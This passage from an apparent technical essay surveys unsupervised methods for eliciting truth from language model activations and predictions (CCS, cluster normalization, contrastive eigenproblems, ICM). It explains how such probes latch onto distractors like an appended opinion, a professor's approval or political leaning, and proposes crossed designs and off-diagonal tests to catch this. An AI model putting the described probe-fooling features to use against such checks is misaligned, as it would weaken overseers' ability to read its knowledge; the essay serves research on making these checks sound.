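A more natural distractor was a sentence stating a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the appended word repeated the word in Alice's opinion. The same shortcut works on substituted passages if the experimenter appends two candidate answers, such as "Germany" and "Taiwan", instead of "true" and "false". Exactly one answer matches the passage, so a probe that detects repetition achieves a perfect loss while picking the false answer after every substituted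 passage.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it.

As a remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs into clusters of similar activations and normalizing each cluster separately. An experimenter who knows which passages are edited could skip the clustering and normalize edited and unedited passages separately. In the model above, this removes m. With only the diagonal cells, it would also remove k, since every edited passage is false and every unedited one is true. The method therefore needs off-diagonal passages, though not their truth labels. With 90% of passages in the diagonal cells, it would leave 36% of the variance due to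 truth.

### Punctuation, tense and a professor's approval

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on less artificial features. They used grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model. They put both solutions in a prompt and asked whether the first was more correct. In each experiment, they picked one solution at random and gave it a feature unrelated to its correctness.

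| Feature | What changed | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The prompt added that a professor had given this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future in place of present | Within 2 points |

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B without any training as an assistant. The methods included CCS, PCA and a prompting method that feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples over several rounds. The researchers also tried a probe trained on labeled number comparisons, an easier task, and ensembles of up to 256 directions.

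The solution that got the feature was chosen at random, so correct and incorrect solutions had it equally often, as in a crossed design. The accuracies don't show whether a method followed the professor or just became noisier. For example, a method with 85% accuracy would lose 10 percentage points if it followed the professor on 29% of problems and otherwise worked as before. Also scoring the answers against the professor's choice, as Farquhar and colleagues did for Alice, would distinguish the two.

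The two features that altered a solution's wording did little damage. This is mildly encouraging for harmless edits, but less so for swapped names, which can contradict both the context and the model's stored knowledge. Wording and length may still cause problems. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute poor results on another task, spotting malicious computer commands, partly to features such as answer length.

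Natural features did more harm. In the test described earlier on political statements from the LIAR dataset, every method except the ensembles of PCA directions followed political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness. But on news comments, those ensembles followed toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Canavan and colleagues also found that cluster normalization gave no appreciable improvement on the problems that included a professor's approval.

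### Ranking every direction that flips

CCS returns one probe, and on some datasets the result depends on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced the loss with a problem that has an exact solution. In one version, each direction n of length 1 gets the value

R(n) = −2 × sum over pairs of (n·x⁺)(n·x⁻)

R is large when the two members of a pair have large scores with opposite signs. Standard linear algebra finds the direction with the highest R, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors, and their values of R are the eigenvalues.

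On Llama-2-7B, the top direction was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS gave stable results. Where CCS was unstable, the top direction's accuracy fell between those of the best and worst CCS runs. On one dataset, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points, and the top direction scored 82%.

The eigenvalues also indicate how many features flip within the pairs. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs seem to isolate a single feature. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

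This check fails on ordinary substitution data. If, for illustration, k (truth) had length 2 and m (editing) had length 3, the data would have a single large eigenvalue of 26 per pair, for the blend k + m, and would seem to isolate one feature. Four balanced cells would have two large eigenvalues, 18 for editing and 8 for truth. The off-diagonal passages would thus reveal the second feature without labels.

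Schouten and Bloem ran a crossed design with negation in place of editing. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the country was right, regardless of negation, and the third by whether they contained a negation. The method requires only that the statements be grouped into these sets of four. The four-version passages described earlier, which cross a false claim with a side edit, have the same structure. No published study seems to have tried a label-free method on them, or on any other crossed set of substituted passages.

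### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that maximizes

α × (sum of log probabilities of the labels) − (number of inconsistencies)

The model computes each label's probability after reading the other examples with their labels, so the sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one concept. The inconsistencies are violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true.

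The search starts from about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any inconsistencies, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels or use the labeled examples in a prompt.

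| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The last column gives results for training on correct labels in the first two tasks and on ordinary human labels in the third. ICM is clearly the stronger method on these benchmarks, but they don't test whether it separates true from false text or edited from unedited text when the two differ. Wen and colleagues found that ICM can't recover a concept that isn't salient to the model. When the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

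Labeling passages by edit status could also be coherent, if the model can recognize edited passages from examples. In the diagonal cells, this gives the same labels as labeling by truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM and related methods as favoring behavior that has a short description under the pretrained model. On crossed data, the outcome would then depend on whether truth or edit status has the shorter description under that model.

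There is little direct evidence on this. Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM in these tests, but they used a closely related method, repeated prompting. They cite *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, as finding that simple methods of this kind produce labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. On a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, repeated prompting ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

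An experimenter could add a control to ICM's consistency rules by requiring an original and its harmless edit to have the same label. A labeling by edit status would always break this rule. The rule would have to act through the repair step, because the penalty for breaking it is tiny. With the usual α of 50, an inconsistent pair lowers the score as much as a fall of 0.04 in the total log probability. The rule also adds some supervision, since someone has to know that the edit is harmless.

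### Using the off-diagonal cells as a test

An experimenter can use labels for the off-diagonal cells to check what a label-free method has found, without using those labels in training. The experimenter fits the method on unlabeled passages, freezes the result, and then scores it on labeled passages from every cell.

The main risk with label-free methods is that they leave the probe's sign undetermined. Suppose a probe tracks only editing and has an off-diagonal AUROC for truth of 0. If the experimenter picks the sign that gives the better result in those cells, the AUROC becomes 1 and the probe looks like a perfect truth probe. The experimenter should instead set the sign on separate diagonal passages, where both kinds of probe get the same orientation, and then keep it fixed. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar in an experiment where Alice gave wrong answers only about companies.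 They set the sign on the other topics and found that almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on companies.

Averages over random starting points can also mislead. If half of the runs find truth and half find editing, the average off-diagonal AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Picking the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, doesn't solve this because both features can have the same loss, so it is better to report every run.

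Choosing a layer or prompt by its accuracy uses labels, even if the probe was trained without them. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally made label-free probes more accurate on TruthfulQA, and that nothing in the method favors one prompt over another. As with supervised probes, these choices should be made on passages that are not in the final test.

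Comparing a label-free probe with a supervised probe trained on balanced data from the same activations can help explain why the label-free probe fails. If the supervised probe passes the off-diagonal test and the label-free probe fails, the activations contain a usable truth signal that the label-free method missed. If both fail, the signal may be missing at that layer or token, and a different label-free method is unlikely to help.
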